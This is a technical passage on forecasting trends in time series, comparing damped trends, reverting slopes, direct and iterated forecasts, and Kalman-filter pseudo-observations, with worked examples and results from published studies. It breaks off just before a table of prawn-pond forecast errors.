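The weights α and β are between 0 and 1. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that a one-step forecast error of e changes the level by αe and the slope by αβe. A Kalman filter for the local linear trend makes the same kind of update once its gain has converged.

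Suppose a noise-free series rises by 2 per step to a peak of 100 and then falls by 2 per step. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the estimates change as follows.

| Steps after the peak | Actual value | Estimated level | Estimated slope | Forecast ten steps ahead | Actual value ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100.0 | 2.00 | 120.0 | 80 |
| 2 | 96 | 98.8 | 1.04 | 109.2 | 76 |
| 4 | 92 | 94.7 | −0.08 | 93.9 | 72 |
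| 6 | 88 | 89.9 | −0.92 | 80.7 | 68 |

At the peak, both estimates are exactly right, but the forecast is still 40 too high. No filter could have detected the turn from past values of this series. After the peak, the filter gets evidence of the turn, but the estimated slope stays positive for three more steps because the filter still gives weight to the earlier rise.

A larger β would shorten the delay but make the filter react more strongly to noise. With β = 0.5, the slope turns negative after two steps, but a single random error of 4 would move the forecast for the fortieth step by 42, compared with 18 when β = 0.2. The prawn-pond forecasts also went wrong by extending a trend past a turning point.

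### Fitting for one step and forecasting for many

Forecasters usually choose coefficients that minimise errors one step ahead. Apart from estimation error, those coefficients also suit long horizons if the model is correct, but they can produce poor forecasts ten steps ahead if the model is only an approximation.

Suppose, for example, that a hidden level follows an AR(1) with φ = 0.98, and measurement noise accounts for a fifth of the variance of the observations. The noise doesn't carry over from one step to the next, so on average the next observation keeps 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784 of the current one's distance from the mean. An AR(1) fitted to the observations therefore has a coefficient of about 0.784. Ten steps ahead, it forecasts that 0.784¹⁰, or 9 percent, of the distance will remain, when the correct share is 0.8 × 0.98¹⁰, or 65 percent.

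A coefficient of 0.958 would give the right forecast for the tenth step, but it would fit badly one step ahead. So the AR(1) is flexible enough for this horizon, and the problem comes from how the forecaster fits it. Green and colleagues prove a similar result for two lags and two steps, showing that for any linear two-step forecast, some one-step linear model can reproduce it. *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data* (Łapiński and Ziółkowski, 2025) cites work in which McElroy also attributes the differences between forecasting methods mainly to fitting and misspecification.

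A state-space model can avoid this error by modeling the measurement noise explicitly. An autoregression with more lags can reduce it, because several recent values indicate the hidden level better than the latest one alone. The remaining option is to fit a separate equation for each horizon.

### Direct and iterated forecasts

An iterated forecast for 24 months ahead applies a one-month equation 24 times. A direct forecast uses an equation fitted to pairs of values 24 months apart. In the noise example, a direct equation for ten steps would estimate the correct share of 65 percent, given enough data.

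Direct equations for long horizons need a lot of data, though. Forty-four years of monthly figures contain only 22 separate two-year periods. A forecaster can use overlapping periods, but these share most of their shocks, so they add less information than the same number of separate periods would. Direct forecasts therefore tend to have more estimation variance than iterated ones, but less bias when the one-step model is wrong.

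In *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods for forecasting macroeconomic time series*, Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) tested which effect is larger. They took 170 monthly series for the US economy from 1959 to 2002, differenced them where necessary and forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. For most series the forecasts began in 1979. They re-estimated the models every month, using only the data up to that point. The autoregressions had 4 lags, 12 lags or a number chosen by one of two statistical criteria.

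The table shows the average ratio of the direct forecast's mean squared error to the iterated forecast's. Figures below 1 favour direct forecasts.

| Series | Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All 170 | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| 35 price, wage and money series | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 35 price, wage and money series | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
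| Other 135 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Other 135 | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Most of the differences were small, but direct forecasts did worse relative to iterated forecasts as the horizon lengthened. At 24 months, for about four-fifths of the series, the most accurate of the eight versions was an iterated forecast. For a tenth of the series, the direct forecast's mean squared error was at least 20 percent higher than the iterated forecast's, regardless of the rule used to choose the number of lags.

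Prices, wages and money were the exception, at least with four lags. Marcellino and colleagues found that in all eight of the price and wage series where direct forecasting helped most, a large part of each month's shock tended to reverse the next month, much as measurement noise would. With 12 lags, the iterated forecasts caught up, so the direct method had mostly made up for a one-step model that had too few lags. The study compares two ways of using the same autoregression, so it doesn't show that either was accurate two years ahead.

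Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reached a similar conclusion from theory and simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. Iterated forecasts do better when estimation error is the main concern, as in small samples and at long horizons, but direct forecasts may do better when the model's dynamics are wrong.

Researchers who work with neural networks often take the opposite view. Krupakar and Kandappan's review describes iterated forecasts as unpopular for long horizons because their errors accumulate. Recent tests have had mixed results. In a small experiment on electricity-transformer data, forecasting only two steps ahead, Green and colleagues found that iterated neural networks had lower average errors than direct ones, though their results varied more between runs. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) reports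 that a direct version of its model did worse than the iterated one at every horizon. Łapiński and Ziółkowski report an average improvement of 33 percent from a method they call direct, but it retrains models on their own earlier forecasts, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using a separate equation for each horizon.

*Leaky-integrator reconstruction* (Yang, 2026) compares forecasts of up to 336 steps on 20 series, including share indices, weather and traffic. The models predicted one change at a time, and Yang added the changes to the last value. The average error was 0.80 standard deviations of the series for a linear autoregression and between 1.6 and 3.8 for seven types of neural network. Direct versions of the networks averaged about 0.9, still worse than the iterated linear model.

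Yang also gave three of the networks the true past values at every step instead of their own forecasts. Their errors built up at least as much, averaging 2.3 compared with 1.8 before. The main problem was therefore that small errors in the predicted changes added up, which is the slope error again. If every predicted change is too high by a hundredth of a standard deviation, the forecast is 3.4 standard deviations too high after 336 steps.

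## Making the slope fade or return to a long-run rate

In the running example, the slope adds 80 to the forecast over forty steps because the model adds 2 at every step. If the forecaster shrinks the slope a little at each step, the forecast for the next step barely changes, but the forecast for the fortieth step can be far lower. The slope can shrink to zero or to a long-run rate.

### The damped trend

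The best-known method of this kind is the damped trend. It modifies Holt's method, the standard form of exponential smoothing with a level and a slope. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, multiply the previous slope by φ wherever it appears:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + \varphi b_{t-1}), \qquad b_t = \beta(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\,\varphi b_{t-1}$$

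The first forecast step then adds φ times the last slope, the second adds φ² times the slope, and so on:

$$\hat y_{T+h|T} = \hat\ell_T + (\varphi + \varphi^2 + \dots + \varphi^h)\,\hat b_T = \hat\ell_T + \frac{\varphi(1-\varphi^h)}{1-\varphi}\,\hat b_T$$

If φ is below 1, the sum can't exceed φ/(1 − φ). When φ = 0.9, this limit is 9, so the running example's forecast rises to 115.8 at the twentieth step and never goes above 118.

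The transition matrix shows what has changed:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \varphi \\ 0 & \varphi \end{pmatrix}$$

The damped trend's transition matrix has eigenvalues 1 and φ, whereas the local linear trend's has two eigenvalues of 1. The remaining eigenvalue of 1 belongs to the level. The forecast levels off as the slope fades, but the past average of 90 still has no effect on where it settles. Pulling the level toward an average requires a different change to the model. Pollock's ARIMA example also levelled off at 118, because it is a damped trend with α and β both equal to 1.

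When φ = 0, the method becomes simple exponential smoothing, which tracks a level and forecasts a flat line. When φ = 1, it is Holt's method. When φ is above 1, the slope grows exponentially, which Gardner and McKenzie consider probably dangerous in automatic forecasting. The table applies several values of φ to the running example.

| φ | Half-life of the slope | Forecast, h = 1 | h = 10 | h = 40 | Limit |
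|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 steps | 101.6 | 107.1 | 108.0 | 108 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 steps | 101.8 | 111.7 | 117.7 | 118 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 steps | 101.9 | 115.2 | 133.1 | 138 |
| 0.98 | 34.3 steps | 102.0 | 117.9 | 154.3 | 198 |
| 1.00 | None | 102.0 | 120.0 | 180.0 | None |

Raising φ from 0.90 to 0.98 changes the next forecast by less than 0.2 and the fortieth by 37. Forecasters usually choose φ to minimise one-step errors, which are almost the same for both values if the series is at all noisy. The data may therefore give little basis for choosing the coefficient that most affects the long forecast.

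### The test on 1,001 series

Gardner and McKenzie developed the method after a 1982 forecasting competition, from which Inder and Snyder later took their 51 series. In that competition, methods with a linear trend had typically overshot the data at long horizons. Gardner and McKenzie removed seasonal patterns from all 1,001 of the competition's series, then fitted Holt's method and the damped trend, choosing the coefficients based on one-step errors. They held back the last 6 values of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series.

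The table gives the absolute errors as percentages of the actual values.

| Horizon | Mean error: Holt | Mean error: damped | Median error: Holt | Median error: damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 13.0 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 17.9 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| 8 | 20.0 | 17.7 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 18 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 11.9 |
| All horizons | 18.1 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

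(The errors don't rise steadily down the columns because the yearly series drop out after the sixth step and the quarterly ones after the eighth.)

Damping did no harm at short horizons and helped more at long ones. Mean errors fell by about 3 percentage points at the longest horizons, but median errors fell by only about 1, which suggests that damping mainly prevented some very large misses. In a subset of 111 series, damping lowered the mean error at 18 steps from 32.5 to 29.5 percent but raised the median from 13.6 to 15.5. The error measure also somewhat favours cautious methods, because a positive forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100 percent, while one that is too high has no such limit.

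Changing the starting values in Holt's method reduced its error more than damping did. In the original competition, the method's mean error at 18 steps was 48.3 percent. The organisers had set the starting level and slope by running the method backward through the data, which often gave negative initial forecasts and distorted the fit. Gardner and McKenzie took the starting values from a straight line fitted to the series, and this change alone cut the error to 24.8 percent. Damping then reduced it to 21.7 percent. A forecaster whose trend model overshoots should therefore check how the software sets the starting slope before attributing the error to the linear trend.

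Damping varied with the type of data. In the subset of 111 series, most of the yearly series had strong trends, and the fitted φ was below 1 for only about a fifth of them, compared with more than 70 percent of the quarterly and monthly series.

Lewandowski's FORSYS, a commercial system in the same competition, damped the trend in every series, more strongly when the series was noisier. It generally had the lowest median errors in the competition but also made some extremely large errors. Its forecasts fell far below the data when a strong trend continued. On the 111 series, Gardner and McKenzie's method had lower mean errors than FORSYS up to 15 steps ahead, but FORSYS had lower median errors beyond the eighth step.

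### Trends that end without warning

Gardner and McKenzie originally saw damping as a practical correction: a trend looks straight for a while, but it can't stay straight forever. They changed their view in McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, where they propose a process in which trends start and stop at random. Its slope follows

$$b_t = A_t\,b_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad A_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } \varphi \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-\varphi \end{cases}$$

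Here $A_t$ is a random switch, not the transition matrix. When it is 1, the slope continues with a little added noise, as in the local linear trend. When it is 0, a new slope starts from that step's noise and replaces the old one.

A slope survives the next k steps with probability φ^k, so its expected value k steps ahead is φ^k times its current value. The damped trend uses the same weights. A run of similar slopes lasts φ/(1 − φ) steps on average, which is nine steps for φ = 0.9 and one step for φ = 0.5. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) treats this run length as a measure of the risk in extending a trend, and suggests simple exponential smoothing whenever the fitted φ is below about 0.5.

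On this account, the smooth curve is an average of paths that bend sharply. In the running example, with φ = 0.9 and no other noise, there is a 10 percent chance that the trend ends at once and the series stays at 100, and a 12 percent chance that it continues through all twenty steps and takes the series to 140. The average at step twenty over all possible end dates is 115.8, which is the damped trend's forecast.

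But the standard deviation around that average is 13.3, entirely because we don't know when the trend will end. If the slope instead faded by exactly 10 percent a step, with no noise, there would be no uncertainty. McKenzie and Gardner note that prediction intervals should be much wider if trends do end at random. We can't tell which version is right from the accuracy of point forecasts, because both versions forecast the same path.

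The 2010 paper mostly did not address how to estimate the random-switch model. Sbrana and Silvestrini (2022), in *Random coefficient state-space model*, provided a simple estimator and tested the model on data from two large forecasting competitions.

### What the fitted method turns into

Fitting a damped trend may produce a simpler model, because many familiar methods are special cases of the damped trend method. In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2009) counted how often the fitting procedure selected each case for the 3,003 series of the M3 forecasting competition. They did this twice, taking the initial level and slope once from a line fitted to the first five observations and once from a line fitted to the whole fitting period.

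| Selected method | Share of series, start from first five values | Share of series, start from whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Damped trend with a slope that updates | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Simple smoothing plus a fixed initial slope that fades | 24.8% | 23.5% |
| Other methods with a fading slope | 16.1% | 18.3% |
| Methods with an undamped trend | 15.0% | 29.7% |
| Methods with no trend | 1.1% | 0.6% |

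Some damping occurred in 84 percent of the series with the first set of starting values and 70 percent with the second, but Gardner reports that in about half of the damped series, it was strong enough to make the trend in the forecasts negligible. In the second row of the table, the slope never updates after the start of the sample, so with φ = 0.9 only half a percent of it is left after 50 observations, and the forecast is practically flat.

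Changing the starting values doubled the share of undamped trends, from 15 to 30 percent. For yearly data, the share of random walks with a drift term rose from 8 to 24 percent. Yet the average error across all horizons barely changed, from 13.5 to 13.8 percent. The selected case is therefore a poor guide to the kind of trend a series has. The result also weakens the paper's explanation that the method succeeds by picking the right special case for each series, since quite different selections produced about equally accurate forecasts.

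### Later competitions and recent tests

According to Gardner, M3 was the only empirical study up to 2015 in which another method beat the damped trend. That method was Theta, which in its best-performing form amounts to simple exponential smoothing plus a constant slope, half as steep as a line fitted to the whole series. Theta did much worse than the damped trend on a set of telecommunications data.

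In a test on a real inventory system, Gardner found that replacing simple exponential smoothing with the damped trend could either cut the investment in stock by 7 percent, or $30 million, or keep the investment unchanged and reduce the average delay in filling orders from 32 days to 26. Holt's undamped trend consistently overestimated demand and would have required unreasonably large stocks.

The damped trend's inventors produced much of this evidence themselves. Gardner reviewed 65 studies that applied exponential smoothing to real data, excluding the forecasting competitions. Only seven considered the damped trend, and he had written five of them.

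The M4 competition, the successor to M3, was meant to check the earlier results on many more series, 100,000 in all (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018, *The M4 Competition*). In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) put "dampen trends/growth rates" first among the principles they drew from the methods that did well. They count Theta as an example because it halves the trend, and they built a simpler method that halves the average past step, though they admit that the half is arbitrary.

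Halving a slope and fading it to zero give similar forecasts over the horizons that the competitions mostly tested. If the fitted line in the running example also has a slope of 2, the halved trend forecasts 110 at the tenth step and 118 at the eighteenth, while the damped trend with φ = 0.9 forecasts 111.7 and 115.3. By the fortieth step, the halved trend forecasts 140 and the damped trend 117.7. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series made up 95 percent of M4, and their horizons stopped at 6, 8 and 18 steps. The competitions therefore support a flatter slope over those horizons, but they provide little evidence on whether it should eventually reach zero.

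The success of these cautious methods in M3 is somewhat more convincing because its main error measure works against damping when most trends point upward. The measure divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value, and Castle and colleagues show that it penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 120 has an error of 18 percent and a forecast of 80 has an error of 22 percent.

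Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes to compare trend methods. In one process, growth followed an S-shaped curve, and the 12 steps to be forecast came after growth had begun to slow, so a straight line should do badly. With 48 past observations, repeating the last value had 5.65 times the average error of the best method, because the curve was still rising. An automatic exponential smoothing procedure, which could choose a damped or an undamped trend for each series, had 2.13 times the best method's error.

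Allowing a damped trend was therefore not enough. A likely reason is that growth had been speeding up for the first 36 of the 48 observations, which favours a φ close to 1, but this is a guess because the study doesn't report damping separately. Forecasts can also err in the opposite direction. When Ebrahim and colleagues extended the horizon to 48 steps, three large neural networks forecast a decline at steps 25 to 48, although the true curve stayed flat.

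*Lead-Time Simple Exponential Smoothing as a Configurable, Uncertainty-Aware Framework for Adaptive Radiotherapy* (Boyd and Tomé, 2026) tested forecasting methods on 340 series of radiation doses to patients' organs, measured at each treatment session. With 5 to 20 sessions left, each method forecast the average dose over the whole course. Holt's method had the largest errors at long horizons. Damping the trend reduced those errors but did not eliminate them. Simple exponential smoothing with a fixed weight of 0.25 on the newest value had the lowest average error in every comparison.

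That weight was close to the best one for this dataset (between 0.22 and 0.27), which gave simple smoothing an advantage. But the damped trend also had to estimate five quantities from a short series, compared with one for simple smoothing. When a series has no lasting trend, the forecaster can set the slope to zero from the start instead of estimating it and then fading it.

### A slope that returns to a non-zero rate

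The damped trend assumes that growth eventually stops. That is a strange assumption for a series that has grown at roughly the same average rate for a century, with faster and slower spells along the way. The semi-local linear trend, the variant that Scott used for the S&P 500, lets the slope return to a long-run rate D instead:

$$\ell_{t+1} = \ell_t + b_t + w_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = D + \varphi\,(b_t - D) + u_t$$

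The slope is an AR(1) with mean D, so its forecast k steps after the origin is $D + \varphi^k(\hat b_T - D)$. The level h steps ahead is the last level plus the slopes for k = 0 to h − 1:

$$\hat y_{T+h|T} = \hat\ell_T + \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\left[D + \varphi^k(\hat b_T - D)\right] = \hat\ell_T + Dh + (\hat b_T - D)\,\frac{1-\varphi^h}{1-\varphi}$$

With D = 0.5 and φ = 0.9, the running example's forecast at step 20 is 100 + 10 + 13.2 = 123.2. The third term approaches 15 as h grows, so the forecast approaches the line 115 + 0.5h. *Multivariate Bayesian Structural Time Series Model* (2018) applies the same slope equation to several series at once and notes that a slope with φ = 1 is again a random walk.

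With D set to zero, Scott's model is nearly the same as the damped trend, but its first forecast step uses the whole current slope, whereas the damped trend first multiplies the slope by φ. The running example would therefore level off at 120 instead of 118. The two limits always differ by the current slope, which matters when comparing forecasts from different software.

Only the slope is stationary here. The level still has a unit root, so prediction intervals go on widening. They do so more slowly than in the local linear trend, because a slope shock now fades and its total effect on the level is bounded. After k steps, a slope shock of 1 has moved the level by (1 − φ^k)/(1 − φ), which gives

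$$V_h = h\,\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_u^2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\left(\frac{1-\varphi^k}{1-\varphi}\right)^2$$

At long horizons, each extra step adds about σ_w² + σ_u²/(1 − φ)² to the variance, so it grows in proportion to h instead of h³. The table uses the same noise variances as before, 1 for the level and 0.04 for the slope, and φ = 0.9.

| Horizon | Local linear trend: forecast | Damped trend: forecast | Slope returning to 0.5: forecast | Local linear trend: standard deviation | Slope returning to 0.5: standard deviation |
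|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 101.8 | 102.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 120 | 111.7 | 114.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 140 | 115.8 | 123.2 | 10.9 | 7.1 |
| 40 | 180 | 117.7 | 134.8 | 29.4 | 11.9 |

In Scott's S&P 500 example, the reverting slope narrowed the intervals but barely moved the central path, probably because the latest slope was already close to its long-run value, D. The last term of the forecast formula is then close to zero, so both models forecast about the same line. The example is good evidence about how a reverting slope affects forecast uncertainty, but it doesn't test whether one improves the point forecast.

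For long horizons, the long-run rate D matters more than the current slope, but it is hard to estimate. With 50 past steps and the noise variances above, estimating D by the average past step gives a standard error of about 0.3. An error of that size in D moves the fortieth forecast by about 9. Fixing D at zero avoids this error but makes the fortieth forecast 15 too low if the true rate is 0.5. As a rough rule, assuming zero is better when the true long-run rate is likely to be smaller than the standard error of its estimate.

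Gardner made a more basic objection in response to a forecasting checklist that advised damping a recent trend toward the long-term one. He knew of no evidence for the advice. He argued that long-term trends also end, and that a lasting change looks at first like a temporary departure from the trend. When a product's sales stop growing, for example, a forecast that returns to the earlier average growth rate will be too high.

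### Borrowing the long-run slope from other series

If one series is too short to show its own long-run rate, similar series may help. Clark (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Mortality*, applies this idea to death rates in about 50 populations, mostly European. The model compresses each country's death rates by age and sex into five scores a year, and each score has a level and a slope. The slopes follow Scott's equation, written here without the noise:

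$$b_t = \varphi\,b_{t-1} + (1-\varphi)\,D, \qquad D = 0.8\,D_{\text{all}} + 0.2\,D_{\text{country}}$$

$D_{\text{all}}$ is the average slope across all countries and $D_{\text{country}}$ is the country's own average, both from the 20 years before the forecast origin. Fading the slope to zero would imply that mortality eventually stops improving everywhere, while never fading it would extend one country's good or bad decade indefinitely.

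Clark chose the weights by trying 231 combinations, which included weights for a third average, taken over countries with similar patterns of mortality by age. The best weight for this third average was zero. Countries with similar patterns can have different trends. For example, mortality improved rapidly in the Czech Republic but stagnated in Russia. So similarity in level or shape is a poor reason for pooling slopes.

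For each country and origin, Clark estimated a single φ for all five scores, restricted to values between 0.80 and 0.999. In 108 of 164 fits, the estimate was at the lower limit. Clark takes this as a sign that most countries benefit from strong damping. It also means that the limit determined φ in most fits, and that a lower φ, with an even faster return, would have fit the data better. Short samples bias estimates of φ downward, which could explain part of this result.

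At φ = 0.80, a slope's half-life is 3.1 years. Over a 15-year forecast, the total change depends most on the average slope for all countries, which has a weight of 54 percent. The country's latest slope has a weight of about 32 percent, and its own 20-year average has 14 percent.

Clark tested the model from six forecast origins, 1960 to 2010, each with a 15-year horizon. The table compares its forecasts of life expectancy at birth with those of two established methods. Lee–Carter summarises mortality in a single index and extends it as a random walk with drift. Hyndman–Ullah forecasts six components with ARIMA models.

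| Method | Mean absolute error (years) | Average error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Clark's model | 1.44 | +0.35 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | 1.44 | −0.66 |
| Lee–Carter | 1.74 | −1.18 |

Lee–Carter and Hyndman–Ullah tended to underestimate life expectancy. Clark's model overestimated it only slightly on average, because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its forecasts made in 1970 and 1980 were too high by an average of 1.7 and 1.9 years, and those made in 2000 were too low by 1.0. Clark attributes the 1970 and 1980 errors to a period of especially fast change. Since those forecasts were too high, the more direct explanation is that life expectancy then rose more slowly than the model's slopes implied. Hyndman–Ullah did better than Clark's model for forecasts made in those two years, but worse for those made from 1990 onward.

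The comparison shows that a model with pooled, reverting slopes can match a good existing method. How much the pooling or the reversion contributed is unclear, because the three methods also differ in how they summarise death rates, how many components they forecast and whether they model men and women together. Clark also describes no separate data for choosing the weights, so the results may look slightly better than they should.

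The reverting slope keeps the model's uncertainty from growing as fast as a local linear trend's, and the prediction intervals were too narrow: the nominal 95 percent intervals contained 86.9 percent of actual values. Clark widened the intervals by a factor of 1.57, based on the size of the test errors, which raised coverage to 93.7 percent. The same factor raised the coverage of the 80 percent intervals from 75.7 to 87.3 percent, which is too high. No single factor could correct both, probably because very large errors were more common than the normal distribution implies.

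As a side effect, pooling leaves the forecast gap between women's and men's life expectancy almost unchanged over time. The scores that control this gap have weak slopes that vary from country to country, so their average is close to zero, and the model pulls each country toward that average. Clark's forecasts of the gap were still more accurate than the other methods', with a mean error of 0.60 years compared with 0.84 and 1.11. Clark suggests a separate φ or separate weights for each score, which would let the gap evolve while restraining the overall level.

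### The cost when a trend continues

If a trend lasts, a damped forecast falls behind it by more at every step. Suppose a noise-free series rises by 2 a step indefinitely. Holt's method would forecast it perfectly. In a damped trend model with φ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the damping also lowers the estimates, so the estimated slope settles at 1.43 instead of 2 and the estimated level stays 0.7 below the series.

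The table compares that outcome with one in which the series stops rising at the origin. Positive errors mean the forecast is too high.

| Horizon | Trend continues: Holt | Trend continues: damped | Trend stops: Holt | Trend stops: damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.4 | +2 | +0.6 |
| 10 | 0 | −12.3 | +20 | +7.7 |
| 20 | 0 | −29.4 | +40 | +10.6 |
| 40 | 0 | −68.0 | +80 | +12.0 |

If these were the only two possibilities, damping would have the lower expected squared error at the fortieth step as long as the chance of the trend continuing was below about 57 percent. For absolute error, the threshold would be 50 percent. So a forecaster has a case for damping if they believe the trend probably won't last for the whole horizon, even if they don't expect it to end soon.

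In this example, the forecaster would notice the problem, because every one-step forecast is too low by the same 1.4. Fitting φ to the data would then push it toward 1, as Gardner and McKenzie intended for series with strong trends. With a weaker trend and more noise, the problem would be harder to notice, and the fitted φ could be well below 1 even though the trend was real. Gardner acknowledges that the method may forecast too low for strongly trending series. He also objects to a rule that would fade the trend to zero whenever the horizon is longer than the history. When he forecasts frequent-flyer miles, for example, mergers and changes in airline policy often leave him with only a short relevant history, but he has good reason to expect growth throughout the forecast.

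## Pulling the level to its past average inside the Kalman filter

A fading slope keeps the running example's forecast below 118, but it can't bring it back to the past average of 90. Dabrowski and colleagues wanted their prawn-pond forecasts to return to a past average without building a new model. In their method, the Kalman filter keeps correcting its estimates after the data stop, using the past average in place of the missing measurements.

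### From an average to a pseudo-observation

While measurements are still arriving, the filter runs as usual, and the forecaster saves the corrected state at every step. At the forecast origin T, the forecaster averages the saved states, either with equal weights or with more weight on recent ones:

$$\bar x = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat x_{t|t} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar x = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda)^{T-t}\,\hat x_{t|t}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda)^{T-t}}$$

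The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger λ makes old states lose their weight faster.

Each forecast step then has two parts. The filter predicts the next state, and then it corrects the prediction as if a sensor had just measured the average:

$$\hat x^-_h = A\,\hat x_{h-1}, \qquad \hat x_h = \hat x^-_h + K_h\,B^*(\bar x - \hat x^-_h)$$

Here $h$ is the number of steps since the origin. The pseudo-observation $B^*\bar x$ is an invented measurement with its own matrix, $B^*$, and variance, $R$. Both are used in the usual formula for the gain $K_h$.

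The forecaster chooses which components to pull by setting B*. In the pond model, the state holds a level, a slope and two quantities that produce a daily wave. A real measurement is the sum of the level and the wave, so B = (1 0 1 0). For the pseudo-observation, Dabrowski and colleagues use B* = (1 0 0 0), which compares the average with the level alone. The forecast for dissolved oxygen therefore keeps rising by day and falling at night while the level returns to its average. The early corrections also shift the wave a little, because real measurements give the filter only the sum of level and wave, which makes its errors in the two correlated.

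R controls the speed. If R is zero, the level jumps to the average at the first step. If R is infinite, the pseudo-observations have no effect. For values in between, the gain settles at some K, after which every step follows

$$\hat x_h = (I - KB^*)A\,\hat x_{h-1} + KB^*\bar x$$

The method amounts to replacing A with (I − KB*)A and adding a constant. This reduces the trend's eigenvalues from 1 to below 1, so its forecast converges to a fixed value.

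### The path of an AR(1)

Take the running example without its slope: a random walk at 100 with a past average of 90 and a noise variance of 1. Each step adds 1 to the variance of the estimated level, and each pseudo-observation removes some of it. With R = 90, the two balance when the variance before the correction, P, satisfies

$$P = \frac{90P}{P+90} + 1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P^2 - P - 90 = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P = 10, \qquad K = \frac{10}{10+90} = 0.1$$

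Each correction then closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the forecast follows the path of an AR(1) with φ = 0.9. The gap of 10 falls to 9, then 8.1, and reaches 1.2 after 20 steps. To get a different φ, the forecaster can set R to φ/(1 − φ)² times the noise variance, which gives 380 for φ = 0.95 and 2,450 for φ = 0.98.

The uncertainty is different, though. The filter's variance settles at 10 before each correction and 9 after it, while the AR(1)'s settles at 5.3. In both cases, the random walk's shocks fade by a tenth each step and add up to 5.3. Noise in the pseudo-observations contributes the other 4.7 of the filter's variance of 10.

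The paths match only once the gain has settled. If the forecaster knows the last level exactly, the gain at the first step is 1/91, because the filter barely changes an estimate that has little uncertainty.

| Horizon | AR(1), φ = 0.9: forecast | AR(1): standard deviation | Filter, last level known: forecast | Filter: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 93.5 | 2.2 | 96.0 | 2.7 |
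| 20 | 91.2 | 2.3 | 92.3 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 90.1 | 2.3 | 90.3 | 3.0 |

After 20 steps, the remaining gap is 2.3, about twice the AR(1)'s. If a sensor fails for a long time before the origin, the level is instead very uncertain, and the first corrections are larger than a tenth. Two forecasts with the same R can therefore return to the average at different speeds.

### A trend that overshoots the average

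With a slope in the state, the pseudo-observations have to turn the trend around as well as bring the level back. The speed is easiest to derive in continuous time, which is a good approximation when the pull is slow. Suppose that only the slope is noisy, with variance q per step. Let g be the gap between the forecast level and its average, and b the slope. Once the gain has settled, the variance of the level, $P_{gg}$, and its covariance with the slope, $P_{gb}$, satisfy

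$$2P_{gb} = \frac{P_{gg}^2}{R}, \qquad q = \frac{P_{gb}^2}{R}$$

The gains are these two quantities divided by R:

$$K_g = \sqrt2\left(\frac{q}{R}\right)^{1/4}, \qquad K_b = \left(\frac{q}{R}\right)^{1/2}$$

The gap grows with the slope and shrinks with the correction, so g′ = b − K_g g. The slope changes only through the correction, so b′ = −K_b g. If we write ω for (q/R)^(1/4) and combine the two, we get

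$$g'' + \sqrt2\,\omega\,g' + \omega^2 g = 0$$

This equation also describes a weight on a spring with friction. The settling rate is ω, which depends on the fourth root of R, so halving it requires multiplying R by 16. The friction is slightly too weak to prevent an overshoot, so the forecast passes the average before settling there.

The table applies this to the running example, with a slope of 2, q = 0.04 and R = 400, so ω = 0.1. Its values come from the filter's exact step-by-step equations.

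| Horizon | No pull | Pull, gain already settled | Pull, level and slope known exactly at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 100.4 | 102.0 |
| 10 | 120 | 99.2 | 117.3 |
| 20 | 140 | 94.5 | 106.3 |
| 40 | 180 | 89.7 | 85.8 |

With a settled gain, the forecast falls no lower than 89.5, half a unit below the average. With an exactly known starting state, the pull is very weak for the first ten steps, so the forecast climbs almost as fast as it would without the pull. It then turns sharply and falls to 4 units below the average around step 41. There is no sign in the past data that the series will drop below its average, so this dip comes entirely from the method. In an oxygen forecast for a prawn pond, it could set off a false alarm, because a severe lack of oxygen kills prawns.

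### The prawn-pond forecasts

The pond data cover 88 days in two ponds. In the experiment with three readings a day, Dabrowski and colleagues made one forecast of each variable, 10 to 12.5 days ahead. They used the four-component linear model and a nonlinear model in which the height of the daily wave also has its own trend. In the nonlinear model, they pulled both the level and the wave height toward their averages.

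The table gives the root mean squared error as a percentage of the range of the data.

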